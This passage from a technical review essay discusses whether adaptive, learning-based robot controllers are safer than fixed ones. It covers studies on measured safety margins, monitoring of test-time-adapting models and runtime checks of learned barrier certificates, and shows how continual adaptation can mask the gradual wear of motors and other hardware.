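The best evidence for the view that a controller is safer with an up-to-date model than with an outdated one comes from *Neural Barriers* (Pan, Catellani and colleagues, 2026). Its controller keeps a robot away from obstacles while a neural network learns how the real dynamics differ from the standard equations. After each update, the method tests the new network on fresh data and uses its recent errors to set the safety margin, so the robot stays further from obstacles when the network predicts badly.

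The method keeps measuring the error instead of assuming a fixed limit ε in advance. Its guarantee holds with a chosen probability if the dynamics and the robot's path change smoothly enough.

In simulation, an unknown force alternately pushed the robot towards an obstacle and away from it. A carefully tuned adaptive controller without the measured margin spent 42.5% of the time inside the forbidden zone. Pan and colleagues' method never entered it in ten trials and stayed an average of 0.36 metres from the obstacle's safety boundary. A cautious controller that didn't learn the force was also safe, but stayed 1.59 metres away. Pan and colleagues then tested their method on a 38-gram quadrotor in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

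These results show that adaptation and safety can be combined, but they are weaker evidence about wear. The simulated force cycled through the same values about every six seconds. The learned correction depends on the robot's state and the time, whereas a weakening motor changes the effect of each command. The method also has to find a command that satisfies the safety condition within the motor's limits, and a worn motor may be unable to carry out any such command, however accurately the model describes the motor.

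The opposing view is that adaptation removes the warning and lets the machine run until it reaches a physical limit. This happened with the oven whose heater was weakening. For learned models, the evidence is mostly indirect, including the calculations for rolling baselines and Yang's decision to make the detector ignore slow changes. None of these studies ran an updating model and a fault monitor together on a machine that wore gradually until it reached a limit.

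The two views are compatible, since an adaptive controller can be safer for most of a machine's life and still give less warning before the machine fails. How serious the reduced warning is depends largely on what operators monitor.

Models that keep updating can collapse without any obvious sign. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor such models, in their case image classifiers and similar systems. They compare the model's average error since deployment with a fixed baseline, its error on the original data, and limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Their main method has to estimate errors without knowing the correct answers, but monitoring a dynamics model is easier because the true next state is available one step later.

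This monitor can detect a model that is failing to keep up with the drift, but it does so slowly because it averages the error since deployment. If the error rises steadily, that average rises only half as fast. If the model adapts successfully, its accuracy doesn't fall, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm even though the machine is wearing out.

A monitor could instead test the safety condition itself, since a model can predict a system's state accurately even when that state is dangerous. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a method for checking whether a learned safety certificate still holds after deployment, with a limit on false alarms that applies whenever the operator chooses to stop monitoring. With slow wear, however, a certificate may hold until shortly before the system fails, which could leave little time for repairs.

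The updated model may contain an earlier warning, which for the warehouse robot would be the rising slip probability or risk of the backup policy. Yang and colleagues tested a simple measure of this kind, an estimate of how strongly each joint's speed responds to a command. After they halved the motor gain, an analysis of the completed runs located the change within one episode in all five cases and estimated the loss of gain at 43%, fairly close to the true 50%.

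They caution that the measure also depends on the robot's behaviour and its contact with the ground, so it can drift even when the dynamics stay the same. A sudden loss of half the gain stands out against this drift, but a loss of 1% a month might not. An operator who kept resetting the measure to remove the drift would also remove the signs of wear.
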